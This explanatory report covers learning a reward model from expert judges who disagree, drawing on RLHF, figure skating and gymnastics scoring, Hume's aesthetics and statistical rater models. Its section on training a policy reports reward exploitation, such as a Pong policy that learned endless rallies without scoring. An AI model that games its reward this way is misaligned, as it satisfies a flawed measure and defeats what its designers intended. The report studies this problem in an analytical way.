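# Learning a reward from expert judges who disagree

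## How a reward is learned from human judges

Reward learning trains an AI system for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People judge examples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system is then trained until its output scores highly on that second model. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now an ordinary part of the field. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists it alongside topics such as safe and multi-agent learning.

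Dancing, drawing and writing are natural candidates for a learned reward, because experts recognise good work in them far more easily than they can define it. But experts also disagree, and no measurement shows which of them is right. Judged sports have the same problem. Figure skating awards medals based on a panel's marks, and it has detailed rules for combining those marks and long public records of which judge gave each one. This report uses "judge" for skating officials, expert reviewers of essays and paid annotators of chatbot answers, since the marks or choices of all three serve as evidence of quality.

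Suppose a humanoid robot has to learn to dance. Nine expert judges watch short recordings of its attempts and either give each dance a mark from 0 to 10 or say which of two dances is better. These judgments are the robot's only information about what good dancing is.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure in a form that later researchers adopted. The procedure uses two neural networks. The policy takes in what the robot senses and outputs the next movement. The reward model takes in a stretch of behaviour and outputs a number.

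Three processes run in parallel. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward model's scores. The software picks pairs of one- or two-second clips of this behaviour and sends them to a person, who prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The software also updates the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) splits the same loop into four phases by counting clip collection separately.

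A reward model is needed because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for any judge to mark in full. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the policy trained on the reward model's prediction of what a person would have preferred.

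A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour. The researchers also used standard robot tasks that have a true score, which they hid. With 700 human comparisons, the policy performed nearly as well as when it trained on the true score. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as error-free comparisons computed from that score.

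The nine dance judges could give marks instead, and the reward model would learn to predict the marks directly. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. However, comparisons omit how much better one dance is than the other. A judge who would mark two dances 9 and 5 and a judge who would mark them 7.25 and 7 both report only that the first dance is better.

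### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn numbers from choices, one needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the reward model gives to dance A. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a judge prefers A is 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, using the gap between two players' points to predict how often the stronger one wins. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction. Christiano and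 colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to average zero.

The algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting it until the formula makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose all nine judges compare dances A and B, and seven choose A. For that pair alone, the best fit gives A a 7/9 probability of being chosen, which means A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 7/2, or about 1.25. The algorithm counts a verdict of "equal" as half a vote for each dance and leaves out any comparison that a judge declines to make.

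Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Without this correction, the formula makes a wrong answer almost impossible when the gap in reward is large, but people occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The correction caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent.

For a panel, the most important assumption is that all the judges share one reward. The formula uses r(A), the reward of dance A, rather than r_j(A), the reward of dance A according to judge j. It therefore treats any disagreement between judges as chance variation around the shared reward.

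The seven-to-two split could arise in two ways. The nine judges may hold the same view of dancing, with the two dances so close that each judge has a 78 percent chance of choosing A on any given day. Or seven judges may always like A's style and the other two always dislike it. The fitted difference is 1.25 in both cases. Showing the judges the same pair again would distinguish the two cases, because about three of the nine would change their answer in the first and none would in the second. But a pooled reward, meaning a single reward model that treats all the judges' data as if one person had produced it, cannot represent that distinction.

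*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes the formula as a widely used approximation, but how much harm the simplification does is hard to measure. When Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Atari video games, policies trained on human comparisons often did about as well as policies trained on 40 percent fewer error-free comparisons. They listed inconsistency between the contractors who labelled the same run, labelling mistakes, and the uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons, but did not separate the effects of the three.

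### How a figure skating panel produces a score

Figure skating gives its judges a much narrower job. Skaters perform a short programme and a longer free skate on different days, and the sum of the two scores decides the result. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, introduced the present system partly because of a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics. The system divides the scoring work between two groups of officials.

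The technical panel consists of a controller and two specialists, all from different countries. They use slow-motion video to identify each jump, spin and step sequence, assign a level of difficulty where the rules require one, and settle disagreements by majority. Their calls determine each element's base value, which the ISU publishes in a table.

Up to nine judges assess quality. They give every element a grade of execution, a whole number from −5 to +5. After the performance they give three component marks, each between 0.25 and 10 in steps of 0.25. Composition covers how the programme arranges its movements in relation to the music, Presentation covers how expressively the skater performs it, and Skating Skills covers control of blade and body. The panel's score for each element and each component is the trimmed mean, which is the average of the marks left after removing the highest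 and lowest. A judge's grade may well be dropped for one jump and counted for the next.

In *Taste or Strategy?*, a study of national bias among skating judges, Liu and Shen (2026) use the example of the free skate that won Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan the men's title at the 2026 Olympics. His quadruple flip had a base value of 11.00 points. Five judges gave it a grade of 3 and four gave it a 2. Removing the highest and lowest grades, one 3 and one 2, leaves seven grades that average 2.57. Each grade point is worth 10 percent of the jump's base value, or 1.10 points, so the judges added 2.83 points and the flip earned 13.83.

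| Part of the score | Who decides it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base values of twelve elements | Technical panel | 99.79 |
| Grades of execution | Judges | 14.89 |
| Three components (8.32, 8.39 and 8.50, each multiplied by 3.33) | Judges | 83.96 |
| Deductions | – | 0.00 |
| Total for the free skate | | 198.64 |

So the judges' marks supplied almost exactly half of the points. But the technical panel's influence extends somewhat beyond its half. Shaidorov landed a quadruple Lutz a quarter of a turn short. That flaw left the base value at 11.50, but under the rules judges are expected to mark such a jump down, and all nine gave it a negative grade. A bigger shortfall would have reduced the base value by 20 percent. If the panel had downgraded the jump, it would have counted as a triple Lutz, worth 5.90. That loss of 5.60 points would have been nearly as large as the penalty if all nine judges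 had given the jump −5.

These figures are for the 2025–26 season. The ISU has since modestly adjusted the base values, according to Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating*. It has also told judges to cap the grade of any element with a visible error, so a high, fast jump that ends in a fall can no longer regain much of the lost score through its good qualities. Slater's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* explains that the division into levels, grades and three components has not changed.

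### Why nine experts give different marks

Even with a job this narrow, skating judges differ by amounts that matter. In the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, a French couple beat an American couple by 0.97 points. Liu and Shen put the typical standard deviation of the judges' scores for one performance at 3.62 points. The robot's judges would probably differ more, because they have no technical panel to settle the factual part.

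Judges could disagree for five different reasons. Severity is a steady tendency to mark lower than other judges, as when one judge gives every dance about a point less than the others. Inconsistency is random variation in one judge's marks for work of the same quality, as when the same recording gets a 7 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday. Taste is a judge's stable view of which qualities make the work good. For example, one judge may value exact timing and another may value risk. A mark shows bias when it depends on something that should not count, such as a skater's nationality or, for the robot, whether a judge's former pupil choreographed the dance. Collusion is an agreement between judges to give marks they would not give independently.

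A single set of marks rarely shows why judges disagree. Suppose eight judges give a dance 8 and the ninth gives it 6. The ninth judge may be severe, have looked away at the wrong moment, dislike the style or favour a rival. The other eight may also have agreed on their marks beforehand, leaving the ninth as the only honest judge. The right response differs in each case. One can correct for severity once one knows its size, and collecting more marks can average out much of the inconsistency. Neither step makes sense for a difference of taste, because the dissenting judge has made no mistake, and averaging helps little if eight judges have colluded.

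### Ranking performances and training a policy

Skating's method of collecting nine marks and trimming them cannot simply be reused to produce a reward, because a skating panel and a reward model use their numbers for different purposes. A skating panel ranks a few dozen performances that have already happened. An error in its marks can change the result only when the gap between two skaters' scores is smaller than the error, and it cannot change how either of them skated. A reward model assigns a number to every dance the robot might perform, and training moves the policy towards the dances with the highest numbers.

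One judge's slight preference can greatly change what a robot learns, even if it would rarely change a ranking of human dancers. Suppose eight of the nine judges slightly prefer four high kicks, and deduct 0.001 × (k − 4)² marks from a dance with k kicks. The ninth judge marks the same way but adds 0.09 marks for each kick, which raises the plain average by 0.01 marks per kick. If a panel used this average to rank two human dancers, one with four kicks and one with five, the ninth judge's preference would shift the gap between them by 0.01 marks, which would almost never change the order. If a robot trains on the same average, the reward is highest at nine kicks, so the policy learns to do nine kicks instead of four in every dance it performs from then on.

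The damage in this example is limited because the eight judges hardly mind kicks, and consider the dance only 0.025 marks worse with nine of them. If they minded kicks ten times as much, the reward would be highest between four and five kicks. Training amplifies a steady error most where the rest of the panel is nearly indifferent, and the harm stays modest as long as the reward model remains accurate about what those judges dislike.

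A learned reward may not remain accurate during training. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the table tennis video game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of events endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and training against that part led to behaviour that did not earn a good true score. The comparisons came from the game's own score, so human error played no part. The result is therefore good evidence that training exploits gaps in a reward model, but only indirect evidence about judges' consistent errors.

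In Enduro, a driving game that was another of their Atari games, the people comparing clips tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, whether or not the overtaking succeeded. The policy learned from this and did better at the game than a policy trained on the real score, which had trouble discovering by chance how to overtake. The judges' shared habit happened to help here, but nothing in the procedure would have stopped the policy from learning a harmful one.

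Skaters train towards the marks too, so the contrast with sport is one of degree. The ISU publishes detailed scores partly so that athletes and coaches can improve later performances. Alina Zagitova won the 2018 Olympic title with all the jumps of her free skate in the second half, where they earned a 10 percent bonus, and from the following season the ISU limited that bonus to the last three. But Zagitova and her coaches took years to make this adjustment, and officials who could change the rule were able to watch. A policy can go through thousands of attempts between one batch of human judgments and the next.

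Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When the policy drifts into dances that no judge has seen, new comparisons give the reward model data on what the judges think of them. This doesn't correct for the ninth judge's fondness for kicks, because that judge will again prefer the new dances with their extra kicks.

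## What judges can be right or wrong about without a ground truth

One judge's fondness for high kicks can change everything a robot learns, so its designers would like to know whether that judge is mistaken. A familiar argument implies that no judge ever is:

1. Aesthetics has no ground truth.
2. Without a ground truth, no judge can be mistaken.
3. If no judge can be mistaken, all marks should count equally.

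Claim 1 is plausible for overall quality, since no instrument measures how good a dance is. But it is false for many of the facts judges consider, such as whether the robot's foot landed on the beat.

Claim 3 fails even if one grants the other two. If no mark can be mistaken, a reward learned from a single judge contains no mistakes either, so equal weighting needs some other justification. Whether one exists depends on why the designers consult judges. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who rate chatbot answers. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to assess. They may supply evidence about some fact, including what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide. Equal votes fit authority best, but Coyne suggests that judges acquire it only if they are a random or representative sample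 of the population and the designers consent to it. Nine dance experts are not such a sample. If their role is to supply evidence, the designers have reason to rely more on the judges with more expertise.

That leaves claim 2, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the view that feelings can't be wrong, then argued against it. On this view, a belief can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers only to itself. So "all sentiment is right", and a thousand people can each feel differently about one poem without any of them being wrong.

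Hume replies that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He says people believe that tastes are equal only when the works are close in quality. This describes how people treat taste, without showing that they are right to treat it that way. Hume was equally sure that Joseph Addison was a far better writer than John Bunyan, and many readers today would reverse that ranking.

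Hume named five qualities that make one judge better than another: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice every ingredient of a work), practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have all five. Judges can be wrong by this standard, although Hume still held that beauty exists only in the mind.

Critics have accused Hume of circular reasoning because he seems to identify great art by the approval of true judges, and true judges by their approval of great art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* reports that more recent interpreters see a regress instead. The five qualities break the circle, but someone must still decide whether a critic's feelings are delicate enough or the comparisons are the right ones. Hume answered that these are questions of fact, however hard to settle. For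 a judging panel, some are fairly easy to settle, though good sense is much harder to test than the other qualities. One can count the competitions a judge has marked, plant a known flaw in a recording to see who notices it, and hide the choreographer's name.

Even true judges would not always agree. Hume allowed for differences of temperament and culture that are "entirely blameless on both sides". For example, a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Interpreters dispute how much disagreement Hume allows, and some hold that his true judges are ideal figures who never differ. On the plainer reading, a panel would still disagree even if every judge corrected every error.

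### Whether both sides can be free of fault

Such a case is now called faultless disagreement. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines it as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short proof that this is impossible. Suppose Ann believes that dance A is better than dance B, and Ben believes that it isn't. Ben's belief is untrue if A is better, and Ann's is untrue if it isn't. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can find out which.

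Kölbel avoids this conclusion by changing the argument's last step. He defines a mistake as believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. He holds that perspectives can differ on whether sardines are tasty, but not on how many chairs are in the room.

Iacona argues in *Faultless or Disagreement* (2008) that no dispute is both faultless and a disagreement. In one example, two wine lovers each praise a different €100 bottle, one a Barolo and the other a Barbaresco, and soon drop the subject. Each was only reporting a preference, so they never contradicted each other. Then a friend tastes the Barolo and says it is no better than his €0.99 boxed wine. The wine lovers argue with him because they think he is wrong. "Better" meant "I prefer it" in the first conversation and something independent of what the speaker likes in the second.

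Others defend faultless disagreement without making truth relative. Hu (2020) holds in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* that in some cases one side believes something false, but both have followed the proper norms for forming a belief. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with a realist account of what statements about taste mean.

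A reward designer does not have to settle this debate, because claim 2 fails even under Kölbel's relativism, which is designed to protect differences of taste but still allows for mistakes about it. In one of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly is prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Kölbel also imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, then studying the paintings and rejecting that belief by Wednesday. He did prefer Matisse on Monday, but he now thinks his belief about Matisse was false.

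Iacona's distinction matters for how designers word their question. When nine judges answer "Which dance do you prefer?", each reports their own preference, and all nine reports can be true. Asking "Which dance is better?" invites each judge to claim more than a preference. Coyne adds a third option, asking what most people would think, which a survey could check. Designers who combine answers to these questions in one dataset are mixing measurements of different quantities.

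### Errors that need no ground truth

Without a ground truth, judges can be wrong only about their own standard or one they have agreed to apply. This allows at least three kinds of error.

A judge who gives the same recording a 4 and later a 9 has misstated their considered view at least once, assuming they have one. But some changes are improvements. Hume noted that a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" and recommended going over a work more than once. Contradictory marks are good evidence of error only if the judge learned nothing in between.

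A judge can also be biased by something they agree is irrelevant. Hume's example is a critic who cannot forget being the author's friend or enemy. We can test for this bias by changing only the irrelevant fact and checking whether the judge's mark changes.

Finally, a judge can misapply a published rule. The ISU caps the grade for elements with visible errors. The cap is a convention that could be dropped next year, but while it stands, a judge who sees a fall and marks the jump above the cap is wrong, however beautiful the jump was. Such an error does not show bad taste, though. Hume thought that the rules of art only record what has pleased people, so a supposed fault that pleases is not a fault. A judge can also apply a poor rule perfectly. Judges have much less to get wrong when the criteria are vague. If the instructions ask only for "helpful" answers, one judge may reward information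 and another emotional support without either breaking a rule.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Self-contradiction is the easiest of these errors to measure, because it only requires showing a judge the same thing twice. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports four years of such tests on 65 to 70 expert judges a year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of the judges consistently scored the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine anything from a Bronze to a Gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

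In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the minimum standard for calling a judge an expert. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large discrepancies more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect repetition and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In each of two studies, fewer than 30 percent of the judges met the standard.

A UC Davis summary of research on repeat tastings is more favourable, reporting that two thirds of the judges showed significant reliability, meaning that their two sets of scores correlated. A judge who scores every wine 2 points higher the second time is reliable in this sense but not consistent. The results are compatible, since most judges seem to have a partly repeatable view of which wines are better, but few can repeat their scores closely. This is mildly encouraging for a reward model trained on comparisons,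 which needs only the order, as long as the judge sees both dances in one session.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies AI training data by comparing the ratings that the same person gave to similar items in two existing datasets, on a scale of about 100 points. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and *PluriHarms* (Li and colleagues, 2026) contains judgments by annotators in the United States of how harmful various English-language requests are. The paper counts a pair of similar items as inconsistent if their ratings differ by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms.

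The PRISM figure probably overstates self-contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 inconsistent pairs and found that only 65 contained identical chatbot answers. In the others, the annotator may have had a good reason to mark one answer higher. In 44 cases the request, the answer and the chatbot were all the same, and the marks differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases show how large contradictions can be but not how common they are.

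Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no preference to report, since a routine greeting offers little to like or dislike. In another 14, the annotator probably formed a view on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If this reading is right, averaging more scores from such a judge produces a steadier number but does not reveal a stable preference.

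PluriHarms also provides some evidence that irrelevant details influence judges. On pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 16.7 percent of the paired marks were more than 30 points apart. But there were only three such pairs of requests, one researcher decided that they were equivalent, and nobody asked the annotators whether they thought the wording mattered.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent judges from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. For this test they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's marks varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from grave ones can look inconsistent on this measure. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of judges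 affects the labels, but only weak evidence that judges who contradicted themselves had corrupted them.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering out the other half would remove a more lenient group along with whatever errors it made. In simulated panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 requests when all the judges came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they all came from the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

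### Three targets for the robot's reward

Correcting an error requires deciding what the reward should estimate, and there are at least three candidates. The average verdict is the mean of the marks the judges actually give. The corrected verdict is the mean of the marks they would give without influences they themselves consider irrelevant. The distribution of verdicts is the number of judges who give a dance each mark.

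Suppose the robot can perform a tango, a waltz or a folk dance. The tango was choreographed by a former pupil of four of the nine judges. Those four give it 9, but without the connection they would give it 6, as the other five do. The judges' tastes differ on the waltz, so five give it 9 and four give it 5. All nine give the folk dance 7.

| Dance | Average verdict | Corrected verdict | Judges giving 7 or more |
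|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | 7.33 | 6.00 | 4 of 9 |
| Waltz | 7.22 | 7.22 | 5 of 9 |
| Folk dance | 7.00 | 7.00 | 9 of 9 |

A robot that maximises the average verdict learns the tango, while one that maximises the corrected verdict learns the waltz. The distribution of verdicts does not determine which dance to learn until the designers add a rule. If they want as many judges as possible to give at least a 7, the robot learns the folk dance. If they want the robot to suit each viewer, it should learn both the waltz and the folk dance and ask who is watching.

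The average verdict is the easiest to estimate, but it is also the hardest to defend because it rewards the robot for using the right choreographer. The corrected verdict removes that incentive, but designers must estimate marks that nobody gave. It also still averages the verdicts on the waltz, where the two sides differ in taste and neither has made an error. Keeping the distribution preserves that difference, but the designers must then make a decision that an average would have made for them.

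Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that a reward should recognise more than one winning answer to a prompt. For each of 107 prompts, three Malaysian participants said whether each of three chatbot answers was acceptable. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, and a reward that recognised a single winner would discard all but one of them. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or as 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

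Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study therefore shows that participants often find several answers to a prompt acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence than the percentage that those answers reflect different cultural outlooks.

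### A lone dissenter and a unanimous school

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Suppose eight judges give the robot's dance 8 and the ninth gives it 4, because only she noticed that its steps lag slightly behind the music. The average verdict is 7.56, and skating's trimmed mean would discard her mark and return exactly 8. The distribution includes her 4 but does not show whether it reflects insight or a quirk. Strictly speaking, the corrected verdict does not help either, since the other eight were unobservant, not biased. The corrected verdict must also cover what judges would say if they had noticed everything they consider relevant. If the eight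 watch the dance in slow motion and lower their marks to 5, the corrected verdict falls to 4.89.

When no physical evidence can settle such a case, Hume suggested showing the critics a principle in examples where they already accept it, then showing that it applies to the disputed case. The designers could play the eight judges a version with a much longer lag. If they mark it down, they accept that timing matters and had missed the smaller fault. If they don't mind even the long lag, the ninth judge has a different taste. The check is worth doing because a policy trained on the eight judges' marks gets no reward for fixing a fault they don't notice.

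A unanimous panel can be harder to correct than a divided one. Suppose nine judges, all trained in classical ballet, each give a street dance a 3. They give the same marks when they judge it again, follow the rules and have no connection to the choreographer. The average is 3 and the scores have no spread, which looks like certainty.

Whether the corrected verdict differs depends on what the judges think they are judging. Hume thought it innocent to prefer one style but "plainly an error" to approve of that style alone and condemn the rest. If the nine agree that a dance's style should not count against it, their low marks are errors by their own standard. If they believe that only ballet is good dancing, they have made no error they would recognise, and no calculation on their marks can supply the views of judges who were not on the panel. The designers then have to decide whose verdict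 the reward should estimate, and recruit judges from other schools if they want the robot to dance other styles too.

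## Severity and inconsistency in judges' marks

Judges from several schools of dance will probably use the same scale differently, so one judge's 6 may mean the same as another's 8. Researchers in educational testing have studied such differences for about a century, mostly in the marking of exam essays, and call them rater effects. Their methods compare the judges with one another, so they need no ground truth.

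### Correcting for a strict judge

Suppose a strict judge marks dances A and B, and a lenient judge marks dances B and C.

| Dance | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Raw average | Corrected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| C | – | 8 | 8 | 7 |

On raw averages, C ties with B and beats A by two points. But both judges marked B, and their marks for it also differed by two points. If that gap reflects severity, we can add 1 to the strict judge's marks and subtract 1 from the lenient judge's. B then stays at 8, A rises to 7 because only the strict judge marked it, and C falls to 7 because only the lenient judge marked it.

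The harm such a gap does to a learned reward depends on which judges mark which dances. If software assigns dances to judges at random, the strict judge lowers the marks of every kind of dance equally. This adds noise, which more data will average out. If the strict judge happens to mark all the tangos, the reward model learns to give tangos lower rewards, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The correction in the table works only because both judges marked B. Without B, we would have only a 6 for A from one judge and an 8 for C from the other, and we could not tell whether C was two points better, the judges differed by two points in severity, or both differences contributed to the gap. Two judges who marked no dance in common can still be compared if each shares a dance with a third judge. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*,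 warn that collecting several marks for each item does not help if one group of judges marks only items that no other group sees.

A single shared dance is also weak evidence that one judge is stricter than the other, because the gap on B might come from inconsistency. If each judge's marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, two equally strict judges will differ by 2 points or more on about one dance in six. The standard error of the estimated difference in strictness is 1.4 points with one shared dance and 0.2 points with fifty.

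### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting points assumes that a difference in severity is worth the same everywhere on the scale. This fails near the ends, since nobody can mark a dance two points higher than a judge who gave it 9 out of 10. The many-facet Rasch model avoids the problem by predicting the probability of each mark. The measurement specialist John Michael Linacre published it in 1989, extending a model of test answers by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For any mark k and the mark just below it,

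log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q_n − s_j − d_i − t_k

- The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge gives k rather than k−1, for example 7 rather than 6.
- q_n is the quality of dance n, which is the same for every judge.
- s_j is the severity of judge j. A higher value makes the higher mark less likely, whatever the dance.
- d_i is the difficulty of criterion i. If judges award high marks for timing less readily than for expression, timing has the higher difficulty.
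- t_k is the threshold for mark k. It allows the step from 9 to 10 to be harder than the step from 5 to 6.

Suppose the quality is 2, the severity and the difficulty are 0.5 each, and the threshold for a 7 is 0. The log-odds of a 7 over a 6 are then 1, so if the judge gives one of those two marks, the chance that it is a 7 is 0.73. For a judge whose severity is 1.5, the chance is 0.5. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that the dance's quality is compared with the sum of the severity, difficulty and threshold instead of with another dance's quality.

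Fitting the model means finding the values that make the judges' actual marks most probable. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity would not change any prediction, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, usually by making the severities average zero. A judge's severity is therefore relative to the other judges in the data, and the model cannot be used to tell whether the whole panel is harsh.

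The fitted model also gives an expected mark for each judge and dance. The residual is the difference between the actual mark and the expected one. A strict but steady judge has small residuals because the expected marks already allow for the strictness, while an inconsistent judge has large residuals in both directions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model assumes all judges are equally consistent. Its residuals can reveal an inconsistent judge, but the model still gives that judge's marks full weight. More general versions, including theirs, also estimate how sharply each judge distinguishes better work from worse.

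### Halo, central tendency and drift

Another rater effect is halo, in which a judge's overall impression influences their marks for separate criteria. A judge who loved a dance may mark its timing high without having paid attention to it. Designers who collect marks for timing, expression and difficulty then think they have three pieces of evidence when they have little more than one. They can detect halo by checking whether a judge's residuals for different criteria rise and fall together.

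Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A judge who gives everything a 5, 6 or 7 hides real differences. That judge also has less influence on a plain average than a judge who uses the full range, regardless of which one judges better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish detect the habit by giving each judge a separate set of thresholds. A judge with central tendency has widely spaced thresholds, because a few middle marks cover a wide range of quality.

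Drift is a change in how a judge marks over time, perhaps through learning or fatigue. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), a study of gymnastics officials, cites an experiment in which competitors got better marks when they performed last than when they performed first. It also cites a study of the 2004 Olympics in which gymnasts tended to get more generous marks when the previous gymnast had performed well. Mignemi and colleagues include a term for the influence of the previous performance and a curve for gradual changes in how well a judge tells good work from bad.

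Drift is a particular problem when people keep supplying judgments throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues recommended. If the judges grow harsher as the novelty wears off, the robot's later dances get lower marks than earlier ones of the same quality. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the robot or the judges changed, but having the judges mark some old recordings again, mixed in with the new ones, would reveal whether their standards had shifted.

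### Generalizability theory and the hierarchical rater model

Generalizability theory measures how much each source of variation contributes to the marks, instead of estimating each judge's severity. The investigator first decides which judges and tasks would be acceptable, and Brennan (1992) stresses in *Generalizability Theory* that this choice can differ between investigators. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI judges each scored the same 977 essays three times. Differences between essays, including the topics set, accounted for 60 percent of the variance. Judges' severity accounted for 17 percent, judges' stable disagreements about particular essays for 14 percent, and variation between repeated scores for 8 percent. The remaining 1 percent came from judges being stricter on some topics. With one score from one judge, therefore, 60 percent of the variance reflects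 the essays. One can predict from these figures that averaging one score from each of four judges would raise this to 86 percent, but averaging four scores from the same judge would raise it only to 64 percent, because repetition reduces only the variation between repeated scores.

The hierarchical rater model corrects the many-facet Rasch model, which overstates precision because it treats every extra judge's mark as new evidence about the competitor. Suppose a dancer's performances vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and judges' marks for each performance vary around its quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. A hundred judges who watch one performance can tell how good it was, but not how well the dancer usually performs. The standard error for the dancer's usual level should be about 1 point, yet treating the hundred marks as independent evidence gives 0.14. *The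 Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) therefore uses two stages. First, the dancer's ability determines an "ideal rating" for each performance, which is the mark that an unbiased and perfectly reliable judge would give. Each judge's actual marks then scatter around the ideal ratings. The model measures a judge's severity by the centre of that scatter and inconsistency by its width.

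Linacre thinks the choice between the many-facet and hierarchical models depends on the judges' role. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* (2003), he writes that if judges are independent experts with their own perspectives, each one adds new information and the many-facet model is suitable. If they are "human scoring machines" who should all produce the same mark, extra judges only check that mark. In practice, judges are usually told both to act as independent experts and to agree on marks. Linacre also criticises the hierarchical model for treating the steps between marks as equal and for ignoring predicted marks beyond the top of the scale, which makes lenient judges look even more lenient.

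The hierarchical model implies that a hundred marks for one tango give the robot little information about tangos in general. A reward model has to score dances that nobody has marked. Once judges have marked enough of the same dances to estimate their severity, designers often gain more by having them mark new dances than by collecting more marks for the same one.

### How gymnastics measures its judges

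The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) uses a simpler method called the Judge Evaluation Program, which still appears in FIG's *General Judges' Rules* for 2025–2028. Mercier and Heiniger developed the program's current statistics from 21 competitions held between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics. The data for artistic gymnastics alone contain 78,696 execution marks, on a scale from 0 to 10.

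The program compares each mark with a control score, which stands in for the correct mark. FIG officials derive some control scores from video after a competition, but not every performance had one, and FIG could not say how officials had obtained the existing ones. Mercier and Heiniger therefore used the median of all available marks for each performance, including any from video reviews.

They found that judges' errors shrink as performances improve, probably because a nearly perfect routine contains fewer faults to miss. A 9.9 for a routine that deserves 9.6 is thus a worse mistake than a 5.3 for one that deserves 5.0. To allow for this, they fitted a curve σ(c) that gives the typical error, measured as a standard deviation, at each control score c. A judge's marking score for one performance is

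m = (mark − control score) / σ(c)

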